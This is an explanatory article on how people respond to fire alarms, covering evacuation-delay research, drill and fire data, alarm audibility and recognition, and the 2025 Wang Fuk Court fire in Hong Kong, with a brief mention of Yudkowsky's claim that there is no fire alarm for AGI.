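# How people respond to fire alarms, and what that implies for an AI alarm

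## What a fire alarm is expected to do

A fire alarm warns the people in a building of a fire, usually with a bell, siren, tone or recorded voice, so that they can get out before heat and smoke reach them. Many evacuation plans assume that people leave when the alarm sounds. Hurley and Rosenbaum write in *Human Behavior* that a few decades ago designers might assume that occupants headed for the exits as soon as they heard the signal. Research has since found that occupants often do not leave immediately.

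The assumption persisted after research had contradicted it. *Modeling Human Behavior during Building Fires* (Kuligowski, 2008) reviewed the computer models that engineers use to check whether a building will empty in time. By then there were more than 40. In the simplest, every simulated occupant starts to leave the moment the fire starts. Others let the user enter a delay or a list of actions for each person, so the result depends on the user's guess about behaviour. If the guessed delay is too short, the building looks safer than it is and may end up with too few exits. Erica Kuligowski, then at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also cited an analysis of American casualties in building fires. In that analysis, over two-thirds of the injured and over half of the dead could have left, but were doing something that kept them inside longer, such as fighting the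 fire or trying to rescue somebody.

People also use the fire alarm as a model for other warnings. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argued that people react to fire alarms without trouble, but that there will be no such alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Fire researchers have tested the first claim.

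### The timeline of an evacuation

After a fire ignites, some time passes before a detector or a person notices it. The alarm then sounds, either immediately or after staff check whether the fire is real. The people inside do various things before they travel to a place of safety. The time between the first alarm or other cue and a person's first deliberate movement towards safety is called pre-evacuation time, or pre-movement time.

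Engineers set two totals against each other. Available safe egress time (ASET) is the time until conditions become deadly, and required safe egress time (RSET) is the time people need to get out. A design is safe if the first exceeds the second. Counted from ignition, the time people need is a plain sum:

RSET = detection time + alarm time + pre-evacuation time + travel time

*A Review of International Research Efforts Related to Occupant Pre-movement Behaviour* (Whiting, 2005) starts RSET at the first cue instead, which removes the first two terms. This is harmless as long as ASET starts at the same moment. If ASET starts at ignition, the comparison makes the building look safer than it is.

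Suppose that smoke makes a corridor deadly eight minutes after ignition. Detection takes a minute and a half, the alarm follows half a minute later, and the walk out takes three minutes. That leaves three minutes for everything people do before they start to walk. If they take four, they will still be in the corridor when it becomes deadly. Wider stairs might save some seconds of walking but would not shorten this delay. Whiting cites a 1999 analysis by Crawford that compared the effects of varying an evacuation model's inputs. Walking speed made an insignificant difference to whether people escaped, compared with how fast conditions worsened, how soon the fire was detected, and how long people took to respond. Yet Whiting judges pre-evacuation time to be the part of human behaviour in fire that engineers can quantify with the least confidence.

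A person's response during that time begins with a cue, which is any possible sign of a fire, such as an alarm, smoke, a shout or other people leaving. Kuligowski describes four phases, in which the person perceives the cue, interprets it, decides what to do, and then does it. The chosen action may be to wait. To interpret the cue, the person has to work out what it is, whether it means a fire, and whether the fire threatens anyone. Each new cue can restart the process. People also tend to assume at first that nothing is wrong, which disaster researchers call normalcy bias, so one ambiguous cue may not get anyone to move.

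Many people decide together whether there is a fire. They talk, watch others and look for information to work out what is happening and what to do, which researchers call milling. Groups often come to believe there is a fire this way, though an observer may mistake it for dithering.

People who hear a fire alarm can always assume that it is false. Faults, cooking, dust, tests and pranks can all set off an alarm when there is no fire, and a false alarm sounds exactly like a real one. *An Overview of Behaviour in Fires* (Canter, 1996) describes a nursing-home fire that killed 21 people. The janitor heard the alarm but assumed it was false until somebody told him in person that it was real.

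### From fear of panic to the study of delay

Gwynne (2016) writes in *A model response* that until relatively recently, engineers and safety managers expected panic to be the main response to a fire, with people bolting for an exit or freezing on the spot. Famous disasters, such as a Chicago theatre fire in 1903 and a Boston nightclub fire in 1942, contributed to this expectation. Wood (1979), in *Behaviour Under Stress*, found that the published accounts of such fires were journalistic and gave few clues to why people behaved as they did.

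Psychologists tried to produce panic in the laboratory. In 1951 Mintz gave groups of people a narrow-necked bottle full of cones on strings. Each person had to pull a cone out, and only one cone could pass at a time. When he added small fines and rewards, the groups did markedly worse at taking turns. He argued that once cooperation no longer benefits whoever is at the back of the queue, pushing in becomes their least bad choice, even if nobody is terrified. In the 1960s Schultz threatened groups with electric shocks unless they escaped one by one through a shared mechanism, and gave each person a button that freed its user and trapped everybody else. Between 17% and 42% of participants pressed it, depending on the group.

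Wood doubted that these numbers carried over to buildings, though they would justify the old fear if they did. The participants had little or no way to talk to each other and no ties to one another, whereas people in real fires are often with their families.

Between 1950 and 1954, the National Opinion Research Center in the United States gathered about 1,000 interviews from more than 70 disasters and found that panic was comparatively rare. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli used these interviews to study when people panic. He linked panic to a belief that one may be trapped, a sense that the group is powerless, and a feeling of being alone in the crisis. *Panic Behavior in Fire Situations* (1979), a paper from the Disaster Research Center he helped found, attributes interest in panic to fascination as well as concern.

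Part of the dispute is about what "panic" means. According to CTIF's *Panic and Human Behavior in Fire & Emergency Situations*, the psychologist John Keating called behaviour panic only when four elements were present: shrinking chances of escape, contagion from person to person, aggressive concern for one's own safety, and irrational responses. Running from flames does not by itself meet any of these criteria. Survivors use the word far more freely, and Clarke (2002) observes that they are usually reporting fear.

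Evidence from fires in particular came later. In *Myth of Panic*, Keating (1982) recalled that when he and Elizabeth Loftus reviewed the psychological literature in 1974, they were struck most by how little relevant data it held. Surveys were just beginning to fill that gap. For *The Behaviour of People in Fires* (Wood, 1972), fire officers gave people at the scene a questionnaire, and the full study covered 2,193 people at 952 British fires. In more serious fires, more people warned others and left, and fewer stayed to fight the fire or telephoned the brigade. People also judged the seriousness of the fire fairly accurately, and neither finding is consistent with a crowd that had stopped thinking rationally.

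John Bryan ran a similar survey in the United States, collecting questionnaires from 584 people in 335 fires. Whiting reports that the most common first actions in Bryan's data were notifying others, getting dressed and gathering the family. In Wood's data, they were fighting the fire and going to where it was. Leaving the building was not the most common first action in either survey.

David Canter's group at the University of Surrey, which included Jonathan Sime, added detailed case studies and a further survey with 578 replies. Of those who replied, 240 became certain there was a fire only by going to investigate, and another 146 because somebody told them. Only 22 gave an alarm as their first cue, but four in five respondents were in houses or flats, few of which would have had an alarm in the late 1970s, and many left the questions on the early stages blank. Canter concluded that he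 could explain what people did, step by step, without appealing to panic. Where people died, he often found a slow response to the first cues and confusion over who should act.

That reversed the research question. A planner who expects a stampede thinks about the width of the doors and may hesitate to tell people plainly that there is a fire, while one who expects delay wants to know what people are waiting for. Canter convened the first seminar on behaviour in fires in 1977, and the proceedings of a later one, published by the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), still called the field "a new and small technical discipline". The field later grew partly because building law changed. Shields and Proulx, in *The Science of Human Behaviour*, point to performance-based codes, which let a designer depart from fixed rules by showing that the building is safe. That calculation needs a figure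 for pre-evacuation time, so the codes created a need for research on it.

Later evidence supports the rejection of panic. Kinkel, van der Wal and colleagues (2025), in *Gaps in Human Behaviour in Fires Research*, find that studies of the World Trade Center in 2001, the Station nightclub in 2003 and Grenfell Tower in 2017 confirm the older account that people misread or ignore cues, look for information and help one another. It is less clear whether panic should be ruled out entirely. Whiting allows that it may occur very rarely, and an episode of the fire-safety podcast Fire Science Show, *The Myth of Panic with Daniel Nilsson* (2024), discusses whether panic can be both a myth and a reality.

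### Where the evidence comes from, and how far to trust it

Most measured delays come from unannounced evacuation drills, in which researchers sound the alarm, film what happens and read off the times. The drills involve no danger, and Whiting calls the suitability of such data debatable. This objection is weaker for the first minutes than for later ones, because someone on an upper floor who hears a bell and smells nothing has the same information whether or not a fire is burning below. A drill cannot show how people would behave once smoke comes under the door.

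Survivors can describe real danger, but they are a selected group because the people who died can't be surveyed. The Surrey survey included no fatal fires and only three serious injuries. Canter attributes this to the rarity of such fires and the legal and social difficulty of approaching the people involved. Fires that people put out without calling the brigade are also missing. Wood tried to make up for the lack of fatal fires by matching six of them with non-fatal fires of equal severity. He judged that inappropriate behaviour had helped to cause the deaths in most of the fatal fires. But six is a very small sample, and whoever made that judgement already knew how each fire had ended.

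Memory is another difficulty. Wood first planned to interview people himself, and reached the scene between a few hours and five days after the fire. When days had passed, people had had time to make sense of the experience, and he had the impression that they described their actions in the best possible light. Managers of hotels, cinemas and factories would not let him speak to staff or trace guests, because they thought that a fire reflected badly on them. Having fire officers ask the questions got him answers soon after the fire, but the form had to be much shorter. There is more reason to doubt remembered times than remembered actions, because hardly anyone looks at a clock between smelling smoke and reaching for a coat. A survivor may correctly remember telephoning a neighbour first but be badly wrong about how long the call took.

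Sime's study of how people choose between exits, discussed in the *Human Behaviour in Fires Summary Report* (2023) from Britain's National Fire Chiefs Council, deliberately used a few highly detailed cases instead of a questionnaire covering many fires. Case studies of this kind can reconstruct who told whom about the fire, and when, but they tend to cover fires that went badly wrong.

Video records timing that people cannot reliably remember. A camera can show that a shopper stood still for forty seconds after the alarm began, but not whether she heard it or what she thought it meant. In real fires, cameras cover only some of the rooms, and smoke blocks their view.

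Laboratory experiments let a researcher change one thing at a time, but simulating a realistic threat raises ethical problems. In 1941 French secretly locked groups of six in a room, let smoke seep under the door and sounded a siren in the distance. Some groups were frightened and others decided it was a hoax. He had to stop abruptly when participants tried to break the door down. Wood concluded that a realistic threat is unethical and that a simulation without one is hardly a simulation. Virtual reality avoids part of this problem because a headset can show flames in a corridor without putting the wearer at risk, but wearers feel no heat and know they can take the headset off. Such experiments are better at showing which of two signals gets people moving sooner than at showing how many minutes either would take in a real building.

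Kinkel and colleagues still list a lack of variety in data-collection methods among the field's gaps, and call for studies of more varied populations. The existing methods partly make up for this because they have different biases. The Surrey survey covered mostly small fires that people had dealt with early, while the case studies covered fires that had grown out of control. Canter found in both that people first explained away an ambiguous cue and then went to investigate. He also counted five research teams in Britain and North America whose separate case studies agreed.

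## How long people take to start leaving

In most drills in schools, shops and cinemas, people start to leave within a minute of the alarm. In apartment buildings, a few people take more than twenty minutes, and in some large fires the average delay was more than twenty minutes. *A Pre-Evacuation Database for Use in Egress Simulations*, by Lovreglio, Kuligowski and colleagues, gathers the times from 103 drills and nine fires, covering 13,591 people in 16 countries. The researchers believe it is the largest collection of its kind. The table gives a selection of the times.

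| Building | Drill or fire | People timed | Mean delay | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four primary schools, Ireland (11 drills) | Drill | 140 to 268 per drill | 8 to 33 seconds | 2 to 12 seconds |
| Four Marks & Spencer shops, UK | Drill | 410 in all | 25 to 37 seconds | 13 to 19 seconds |
| University library, UK | Drill | 247 | 1.2 minutes | 0.7 minutes |
| Office, 13 floors, Canada | Drill | 458 | 1.4 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
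| Cruise ship | Drill | 1,228 | 3.1 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| Two apartment buildings with good alarms, Canada | Drill | 42 and 80 | 2.7 and 3.3 minutes | 2.7 and 3.0 minutes |
| Two apartment buildings with poor alarms, Canada | Drill | 55 and 79 | 8.3 and 10.2 minutes | 7.3 and 8.2 minutes |
| Office, 14 floors, Australia | Fire, no alarm | 106 | 5.4 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Apartment building, 30 floors, Canada | Fire, early morning, poor alarm | 103 | 13.2 minutes | 9.1 minutes |
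| World Trade Center, 1993 | Fire, no alarm | 85 and 46 | 11.3 and 28.4 minutes | 58.5 and 43.5 minutes |
| High-rise hotel, Houston | Fire, no alarm | 47 | 21.1 minutes | 55.5 minutes |
| MGM Grand Hotel, Nevada | Fire, no alarm | 536 | 73.6 minutes | 73.4 minutes |

The school times are for whole classes, because each class leaves together. In the university library, individual delays ranged from about 10 to 200 seconds, according to Whiting.

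Preparation can account for most of the delay before people start leaving. In Russian kindergartens, the mean delay was 27 seconds in summer and four minutes in winter, presumably because the staff had to dress the children first. In another winter drill, where the children went out in blankets, the mean was 39 seconds.

People who have been told about a drill can also be slow to start leaving. In a Chinese store that had announced its drill, 294 people took 1.45 minutes on average to start, longer than in any of the seven unannounced drills in British and Swedish shops. This is only one store, and it may have differed from the others in many ways.

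Office workers usually start leaving quickly. Fire Engineering's *Minimizing Evacuation Response Times in Fires* describes unannounced drills in three Canadian government buildings, where cameras recorded more than 1,000 people and the mean delay was 50 seconds. Todd (2019), in *Pre-Movement Times in UCL Heritage Buildings*, cites two pieces of guidance that expect office workers to start within 20 seconds, but no office drill in the database has a mean that low. By contrast, Whiting reports that when Olsson and Regan timed evacuations at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, the delays were much shorter than published predictions.

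### Apartment drills with good and poor alarms

The figures for the four apartment buildings in the table come from one set of drills, reported in *Time Delay to Start Evacuating Upon Hearing a Fire Alarm* (Proulx, 1994). Proulx filmed the evacuations of the buildings, which were mid-rise with about 100 apartments each. The residents included children, elderly people and people with disabilities, and the local fire departments took part. The database lists the drills as unannounced, but residents had received a memo saying there would be one sometime in the coming week. The memo could have shortened the delay by preparing people to leave, or lengthened it by letting them guess that there was no fire.

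The first people started leaving after 30 seconds and the last after more than 24 minutes. Most of those who heard the alarm started after about two and a half minutes. Whiting notes that audibility varied enormously, and that some residents learned of the drill only from other people or from fire engine sirens. Those who knew about the drill got dressed, collected valuables, looked for children and pets, or went out on the balcony.

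Lovreglio and colleagues separate the two buildings where the alarm worked well from the two where it performed poorly. Pooling each pair, the 122 people with good alarms took a mean of about 3.1 minutes to start leaving, and the 134 people with poor ones took about 9.4 minutes. The same team used the same method in all four buildings, so differences in measurement are unlikely to explain the threefold gap. With only four buildings, though, the residents of one may have been slower for other reasons. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Evacuation* gives 2.5 to 5.3 minutes for experiments in mid-rise housing, close to the good-alarm buildings and well below the others.

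The nine minutes include more than hesitation, because they were counted from when the alarm started. For a resident who heard nothing until a neighbour knocked, most of the recorded delay came before the first cue, so it falls outside pre-evacuation time as defined earlier. An engineer still needs the whole interval, because the fire grows throughout it. But someone who wants to shorten it has to know which part is long, since a louder alarm won't help a person who has already heard it and is looking for a pet.

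In drills in Dutch road tunnels, the measured delay before people left depended heavily on when timing started. The researchers held back the recorded announcement until about five or six minutes into the drill. In six of these drills, all 163 people stayed until they heard it, then left an average of half a minute to a minute and three-quarters later. They took six to eight minutes from the start of the drill, but were about as quick as office workers when timed from the announcement.

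*The Time Delay To Start Evacuation* (Proulx and Fahy, 1997) reviews the apartment drills together with drills in two mid-rise office buildings. The office workers started leaving much sooner, even though they had no notice of the drills. Whiting attributes this to audible alarms, training and fire wardens. The office workers also had much less to do before leaving, and most of them only gathered valuables. People in an office don't have to get dressed or find a child, so some of the gap between offices and homes would probably remain even if the alarms were equally good.

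### The two towers of the World Trade Center in 1993

On 26 February 1993 a bomb exploded beneath the World Trade Center in New York, killing six people. More than 1,000 others were injured on their way out. Occupants who heard an alarm were supposed to gather at the core of their floor and wait for instructions over the loudspeakers. The bomb destroyed the control centre, so no alarm sounded and no instructions came, and people had to decide for themselves whether to leave.

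Fahy and Proulx (1997), in *Human Behavior In The World Trade Center Evacuation*, sent a survey to about 1,600 people on the fire safety teams of the two 110-storey towers, and more than 400 replied. Although they were on fire safety teams, 79% of respondents from Tower 1 and 90% from Tower 2 had never practised moving even to another floor, Whiting reports.

Delays in Tower 1 ranged from zero to more than four hours, with a mean of 11 minutes. In Tower 2 they ranged from zero to just over three hours, with a mean of 25 minutes. The database has means of 11.3 minutes for one group and 28.4 for the other, but the groups aren't labeled by tower, and 28.4 is slightly higher than Whiting's 25. It also has delay times for only 131 people, fewer than a third of those who replied.

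The explosion was closer to Tower 1, and more of the people there recognised at once that something serious had happened. Two-thirds of the people in Tower 1 left without anyone in authority telling them to, compared with half in Tower 2. This fits the difference in mean starting times, since people who get a stronger cue have less to find out before they leave. It does not explain why some people started hours later. Smoke had spread up the stairs and lift shafts, and nearly everyone who tried to walk through it had to turn back or take shelter at some point. Some late starters may have reasonably judged that they were better off staying where they were.

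Fire Engineering's *Have We Learned the Evacuation Lessons?* quotes an estimate that people in the complex spent a total of about 100,000 hours looking for information and a way out.

### Why a few people start very late

Most people in that group probably started leaving much sooner than the mean of 11 minutes. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the times are spread, was 58 minutes. Since no time can be below zero, a spread five times the mean must come from a few people who waited a very long time.

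Most sets of delays have this lopsided, or skewed, shape, with many people starting early and a long tail of late starters. One reason is that a delay has a lower limit but no upper one. Another is that causes of delay can multiply each other's effects. A parent with three children may take three times as long over every task as someone alone, and if a faint alarm makes both start late, the gap between them remains.

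When many independent factors multiply, the logarithm of the result is a sum, and sums of many independent terms tend towards the familiar bell curve. A quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve has a lognormal distribution. Two numbers describe it. The median is the time by which half the people have started. The log standard deviation, written σ, is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the times, and it sets the length of the tail. The time by which a given share of people have started is

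time = median × e^(zσ)

where z comes from the ordinary bell curve and is 1.645 for 95% of people.

If start times are lognormal with a median of 2 minutes and a σ of 1, close to the 0.967 that Lovreglio and colleagues fitted to their data from offices outside the World Trade Center, the slowest 5% start leaving after about 10 minutes (the median times e^1.645, or about 5.2). In a building with 200 people, that is ten people. The slowest 1% start after about 20 minutes. The mean is 3.3 minutes, well above the median, because the late starters pull it up. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put more than a fifth of the start times before the alarm went off.

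How long the slowest people take to start leaving depends heavily on σ. For a median of 2 minutes, the slowest 5% take more than about 5 minutes if σ is 0.574, the value fitted to British and Swedish shops, and more than about 28 minutes if it is 1.613, the value fitted to the World Trade Center.

The formula can also be used to estimate medians for the two World Trade Center groups. A lognormal curve with the mean and standard deviation of the group of 85 has a median of about 2 minutes, and the same calculation for the group of 46 gives about 15 minutes. If the curve is right, the typical difference between the towers was larger than the means suggest. But there is considerable doubt about the curve, because only ten points on the original curves were available.

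The time people take to start leaving need not follow a lognormal curve. Lovreglio and colleagues also fitted three other skewed curves (gamma, loglogistic and Weibull), chosen partly because common evacuation programs accept them, and with a few exceptions all four fitted about equally well. None fitted the pooled office data well. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the lognormal scored 0.55 for the offices and almost exactly 1 for a single drill in a British theatre. Much of the poor fit comes from pooling, because one curve cannot closely match both a building where people left in half a minute and another where they took five minutes. An engineer who uses the pooled curve is in effect averaging over buildings that differ in ways the data do not fully record.

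### What the delay does to a safety calculation

Suppose detection takes 1 minute, the alarm sounds at once, people take 5 minutes to start leaving, and the walk out takes 4. They need 10 minutes in total. If conditions become deadly after 8, the design falls short by 2 minutes.

| Change | Detection | Delay | Travel | Total | Margin against 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 2 minutes short |
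| Halve the travel time | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 | None |
| Halve the delay | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 7.5 | Half a minute to spare |

Halving the travel time saves 2 minutes, which gets people out just as conditions become deadly. They get out half a minute earlier if the delay is halved instead, because that saves 2.5 minutes. Halving the delay saves more in this example only because the delay was longer than the travel time.

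The result changes when delays vary from person to person. If detection still takes 1 minute, travel takes 4 and the limit is 8, anyone who takes more than 3 minutes to start is too late. If delays follow the lognormal curve above, with its median of 2 minutes, the typical person gets out with a minute to spare, but 34% of people do not get out in time. Halving the travel time reduces that to 18%. Halving everyone's delay reduces it to 14%, even though the median delay is only half as long as the walk, because the people in danger are those who start late, and halving a long delay saves more time than halving a 4-minute walk.

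Both calculations assume that travel time is the same for everybody, which isn't true in a crowded building. Whiting describes simulations by Spearpoint in which adding the longest delay to the travel time overstated the total evacuation time. The crowd's travel time includes queueing, but someone who starts last may find the stairs empty. In the model, queues largely determined how long the evacuation took when people's delays were similar, and the delays largely determined it when they varied widely.

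Travel time matters more in some buildings. The Home Office's *Strategies for evacuation of occupants from high-rise residential buildings involved in fire* (2024) describes live tests from May 2022 in a disused 17-storey block. Volunteers waited outside the apartment doors for the signal, so the tests left out most of the usual delay between an alarm and the first step. With one staircase, 80 people still needed 19 minutes and 15 seconds to get out. With a separate staircase for the firefighters, 79 people needed 9 minutes and 2 seconds. Some volunteers walked on crutches, others moved dummies in evacuation chairs, and the two tests differed in more than the stairs. Even so, the second staircase may have saved about ten minutes, which is longer than the average delay in most of the drills in the database. Residents starting from their beds would take extra time to start leaving, which these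 tests did not measure.

### Whether drills match real fires

The three longest mean delays in the database all come from fires in American high-rise hotels and offices. There was no alarm in any of these fires, or in the Australian office fire, whereas nearly all the drills began with one. Comparing these fires with the drills therefore mixes the effect of a real fire with the effect of having no alarm, so it can't show how much, if at all, drills understate the delay.

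The apartment buildings allow a closer comparison between drills and fires. The Canadian apartment fire, the Forest Laneway fire, happened in the early morning, and the alarm performed poorly. The mean delay was 13.2 minutes, compared with 8.3 and 10.2 minutes in the drills with poor alarms. In a fire at about 3:30 a.m. in an 18-storey Australian apartment building, the mean delay for 26 people was 10.7 minutes. Individual delays ranged from one minute to more than 20, which Whiting reports was comparable to drills held under similar conditions, with the alarm sounding and the fire brigade present. When the warning is equally poor, then, delays in drills and fires differ by a few minutes, and the time of day may explain part of the difference.

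The fire figures are also less exact. Forest Laneway residents answered a questionnaire up to three weeks after the fire and tended to round their times to the nearest five minutes or even half hour.

Averages from both drills and fires have a more serious flaw, which is that they leave out people who never start to leave. Whiting describes two night-time drills in Northern Ireland, in homes for people with learning difficulties. Three of ten residents left one home, and ten of twelve left the other. The database has an entry for UK residential care with 13 people and a mean starting time of a minute and a half. Thirteen residents left in Whiting's two drills, so the entry very probably describes those drills. If so, its reassuringly short mean omits the nine residents who stayed inside. In the Forest Laneway fire, 71% of the residents surveyed had decided not to try to leave.

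Drills could also overstate the delay, because a real fire may involve smoke, shouting and flames that a drill lacks. This matters most for people close to the fire. Whiting cites observations by Pauls and Jones that people far from the fire stay relaxed in real fires too. For them, a drill with the same alarm at the same time of day is probably a fair guide. Drills are a poor guide to fires in which the alarm fails, which produced the longest delays on record.

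Some people leave at once. After a night fire spread to a terrace of houses in Chester, England, 34% of the 29 people who returned a questionnaire said getting out was among their first actions. When fire broke out in the Cook County Administration Building in Chicago at about five on a Friday afternoon in 2003, office workers who were ready to go home left, while others finished packing up. Proulx and Reid (2006) describe an employee on the fire floor who smelled smoke, went to look and saw flames in a storage room. She told the others, picked up her belongings and took the lift down.

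People who start leaving quickly can still be trapped. In the Australian office fire, the people Whiting describes took between one and six minutes to start leaving. Three people on Level 13 took about six minutes, and by then smoke had cut them off. Six people on Level 3, where the fire began, responded very quickly, but the fire was between them and the exit. Smoke overcame them, and the fire brigade brought them out.

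## Whether the alarm is heard, understood and believed

A fire alarm can get people moving only if they hear it, recognise it as a fire alarm and think it may be real. Someone asleep behind two closed doors may not hear it. A shopper may mistake the tone for a telephone, and an office worker who knows the sound well may assume it is a test.

### Loudness, doors and sleep

An increase of 10 decibels means ten times the sound power, which people hear as roughly twice as loud. Canadian Consulting Engineer explains that Canadian codes require at least 75 decibels in a bedroom, to wake sleepers, and allow no more than 100, to protect people's hearing. The sound of an alarm in the corridor can therefore lose at most 25 decibels on its way to a bed.

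Closed doors can easily make an alarm too quiet at the bed. Suppose, for illustration, that the apartment's front door removes 25 decibels and the bedroom door another 15. Even an alarm at the permitted maximum reaches the bed at 60 decibels, with about a thirtieth of the required sound power. A louder alarm would exceed the limit, so designers often have to put a sounder inside every apartment. The loss also depends on how many rooms the sound has to cross, how large they are and how much soft furniture they contain. This loss of sound probably explains part of the difference between the four Canadian apartment buildings, where residents with poor alarms took three times as long to start leaving.

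Canadian Consulting Engineer advises against very loud alarms in corridors and stairwells, because people on the stairs need to be able to hear each other talk. For people who can't hear an alarm at any volume, designers can add strobe lights or devices that vibrate.

Children are especially hard to wake. In *Non-awakening in Children in Response to a Smoke Detector Alarm* (1999), the Australian psychologist Dorothy Bruck tested 20 children aged 6 to 17 by sounding an alarm in their homes on two nights, at about 60 decibels. Most of them slept through it at least once. Sixty decibels is well below the Canadian minimum of 75, so the experiment does not show that an alarm at the minimum would fail, but 60 is the level that would reach the bed in the example above.

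Adults who do wake may still be slow to leave. *A study of staff pre-evacuation behaviors in a Malaysian hotel*, by Noumeur, Lovreglio and colleagues, summarises experiments by Kobes and others in a real hotel and a virtual copy of it. Participants took 103 seconds on average to start leaving, and the slowest took almost 15 minutes. Those in the real hotel, who were asleep when the alarm sounded, took longer than those in the virtual one. Some of that difference may come from the virtual setting, because people in a simulation don't have to get dressed.

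### The silent alarms at Wang Fuk Court

On 26 November 2025, fire spread through seven of the eight towers of Wang Fuk Court, a housing estate in Hong Kong, and killed 168 people. The fire began in mid-afternoon, when most people are awake, but the alarms did not sound. On 29 October 2026, the government published a judge-led committee's report on the fire. Its main findings blame the renovation contractor, its consultant and four government departments (*Who is to blame for Hong Kong's deadly 2025 fire?*, 2026).

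The alarms were off because of work on the water supply. Contractors were renovating all eight towers, and the main contractor wanted the fire-service water tanks drained. An electrician from the property manager, ISS EastPoint, helped with this and switched off the fire pumps. The company's lawyer called it an accident, according to The Standard's *Owners’ committee faults delayed government action in Wang Fuk Court fire hearing*. The same main switch also controlled the alarms. The Standard's *Oversight failures exposed as fire safety systems found disabled for months* puts the outage at more than six months. When the hearings opened in March 2026, the committee's lawyer said alarms had been shut down in seven blocks, according to Otago Daily Times' *HK inferno*. The committee's final count was all eight, according to HK01's *宏福苑報告*, a Chinese-language account of its report.

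Several people could have found the fault. China Status Development and Engineering, a fire-services contractor, filed 93 notices between 7 April and the day of the fire to tell the Fire Services Department that the hydrant system was shut down. HK01 reports that the company never sent anyone to look at the equipment. In one notice discussed at the hearings, the company did not declare that the alarm was also off, according to The Standard. The department's inspectors visited the estate repeatedly but never entered the pump room or checked the switches, a second HK01 article reports.

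On 19 November, a week before the fire, a worker from another contractor, Victory Fire Engineering, was replacing damaged call points, the devices people press to raise the alarm. He discovered that the main switches were off in all eight blocks, and his colleague Wong Kin-wa reported it to a supervisor (China Daily, 2026). Wong also asked the estate's management office for the shutdown notices, and he testified that the staff failed to provide them (RTHK, 2026). The switches stayed off, and the committee concluded that if Victory and the property manager had done their duty, the alarms would almost certainly have been working on the day of the fire.

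The Straits Times' *Hong Kong fire* describes footage of residents of one block trying and failing to set off the alarm by hand during the fire, and another clip in which voices say there is no fire alarm. A fire officer named Hui ordered his team to sound the alarms in nearby buildings, and when the alarms failed in three of them, he realised that the estate's system was probably defective. He told the committee that the fire service had no guidelines for evacuating residents when an alarm system is not working, China Daily (2026) reports.

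In July 2026, a lawyer for a director of China Status claimed that fire alarms would not have saved lives in Tai Po. The judge called the comments "hardly acceptable" (Wong, 2026, *Claim that fire alarms would not have saved lives in Tai Po*). The committee later counted delayed evacuation among the causes of the heavy loss of life.

After the committee published its report, *It could send several hundred people to their deaths* (Apps, 2026) reconstructed the timeline of the fire. A camera recorded faint smoke at the foot of the first tower, Wang Cheong House, at 2.33pm. At 2.42 a man shouted that someone smoking had started a fire, and at 2.50 a resident phoned the fire service. At about 2.58 the netting around the scaffolding caught fire, the flames reached the roof in less than a minute, and black smoke filled both staircases.

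A working alarm set off at 2.50 would have given residents of that tower eight minutes. In the Canadian apartment drills, people with good alarms took about three minutes on average to start leaving. That would have left five minutes for the stairs in a 32-storey building, which is too little for many people on the upper floors. An alarm at 2.42 would have given them sixteen minutes, and many more might have got out. The lawyer's claim is weaker still for the other six towers that burned, because the fire reached them later and an alarm would have given their residents more time.

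Many residents would also have needed the extra time. Of those who died, 114 were 65 or older, according to The Straits Times' *Hong Kong wraps up probe into ‘preventable’ Wang Fuk Court fire*. Residents also couldn't rely on seeing the fire, because contractors had covered apartment windows with foam boards for about 15 months. Lai (2026), in *Wang Fuk Court fire report uncovers six major deficiencies in departments*, reports that the committee thought the boards could delay evacuation by blocking the view. Some people learned of the fire from neighbours. One survivor, Lam Yin-ming, testified that she was able to escape because another resident, who died, had warned her.

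### What people think the tone means

Fire alarms sound different from one building to the next, so an international standard, ISO 8201, defines one evacuation signal, the temporal-three. It is three half-second pulses separated by half-second gaps, then a pause of a second and a half, repeated. The pattern stays the same whatever device makes the sound. It is supposed to mean "evacuate the building immediately". The 1995 Canadian building code made it compulsory in new buildings.

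Guylène Proulx, who ran the apartment drills, and the audiologist Chantal Laroche tested whether the public knew it. National Research Council Canada reported in 2001 that they approached 307 people in shopping centres, offices, libraries and airports and played each one six warning sounds through headphones. After each sound, the interviewer asked whether the person had heard it before, what they thought it meant, and how urgent it felt on a scale from 1 to 10.

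| Sound | Said they had heard it before | Identified it correctly | Mean urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car horn | 97% | 98% | 4.93 |
| Truck reversing | 91% | 71% | 5.60 |
| Industrial warning buzzer | 81% | 2% | 4.91 |
| Temporal-three | 71% | 6% | 3.97 |
| Fire bell | 58% | 50% | 7.17 |
| Slow whoop fire alarm | 52% | 23% | 6.01 |

Only 17 of the 307 people recognised the temporal-three as a fire or evacuation alarm. Most who got it wrong thought it was a domestic sound, such as a busy telephone line or an alarm clock, and on average they found it the least urgent of the six sounds. The old-fashioned bell was rated the most urgent, but only about half the participants (155) identified it correctly.

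This is almost certainly the origin of a figure in an article Proulx co-wrote the following year for Canadian Consulting Engineer, which says that 94% of building occupants are not familiar with the signal and do not know that it means they should leave. The 94% matches the share who did not identify the signal, but not the share who were unfamiliar with it, because 71% said they had heard the sound before. Many of them had perhaps heard it without learning what it was, or were thinking of a telephone that sounded similar.

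Participants heard the sounds through headphones, which removed much of what would help a person recognise an alarm in a real building. A real alarm is loud, comes from every direction and may have flashing lights, and other people react to it. But the interviewers stressed that all six sounds were used in and around large buildings like the one the participant was standing in, which should have made a fire alarm easier to guess. The study is also 25 years old, and more people will have had a chance to learn the temporal-three as more buildings use it, so 6% is a poor estimate of how many would recognise it now.

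Participants who identified a sound as a fire alarm generally rated it as significantly more urgent. Proulx and Laroche took this as evidence that urgency depends on what a person thinks a sound means. People could also be guessing that a sound is a fire alarm because it is harsh and alarming. Teaching the public to recognize the signal would make it seem more urgent without changing the sound if meaning matters, but designers would do better to change the tone if harshness does.

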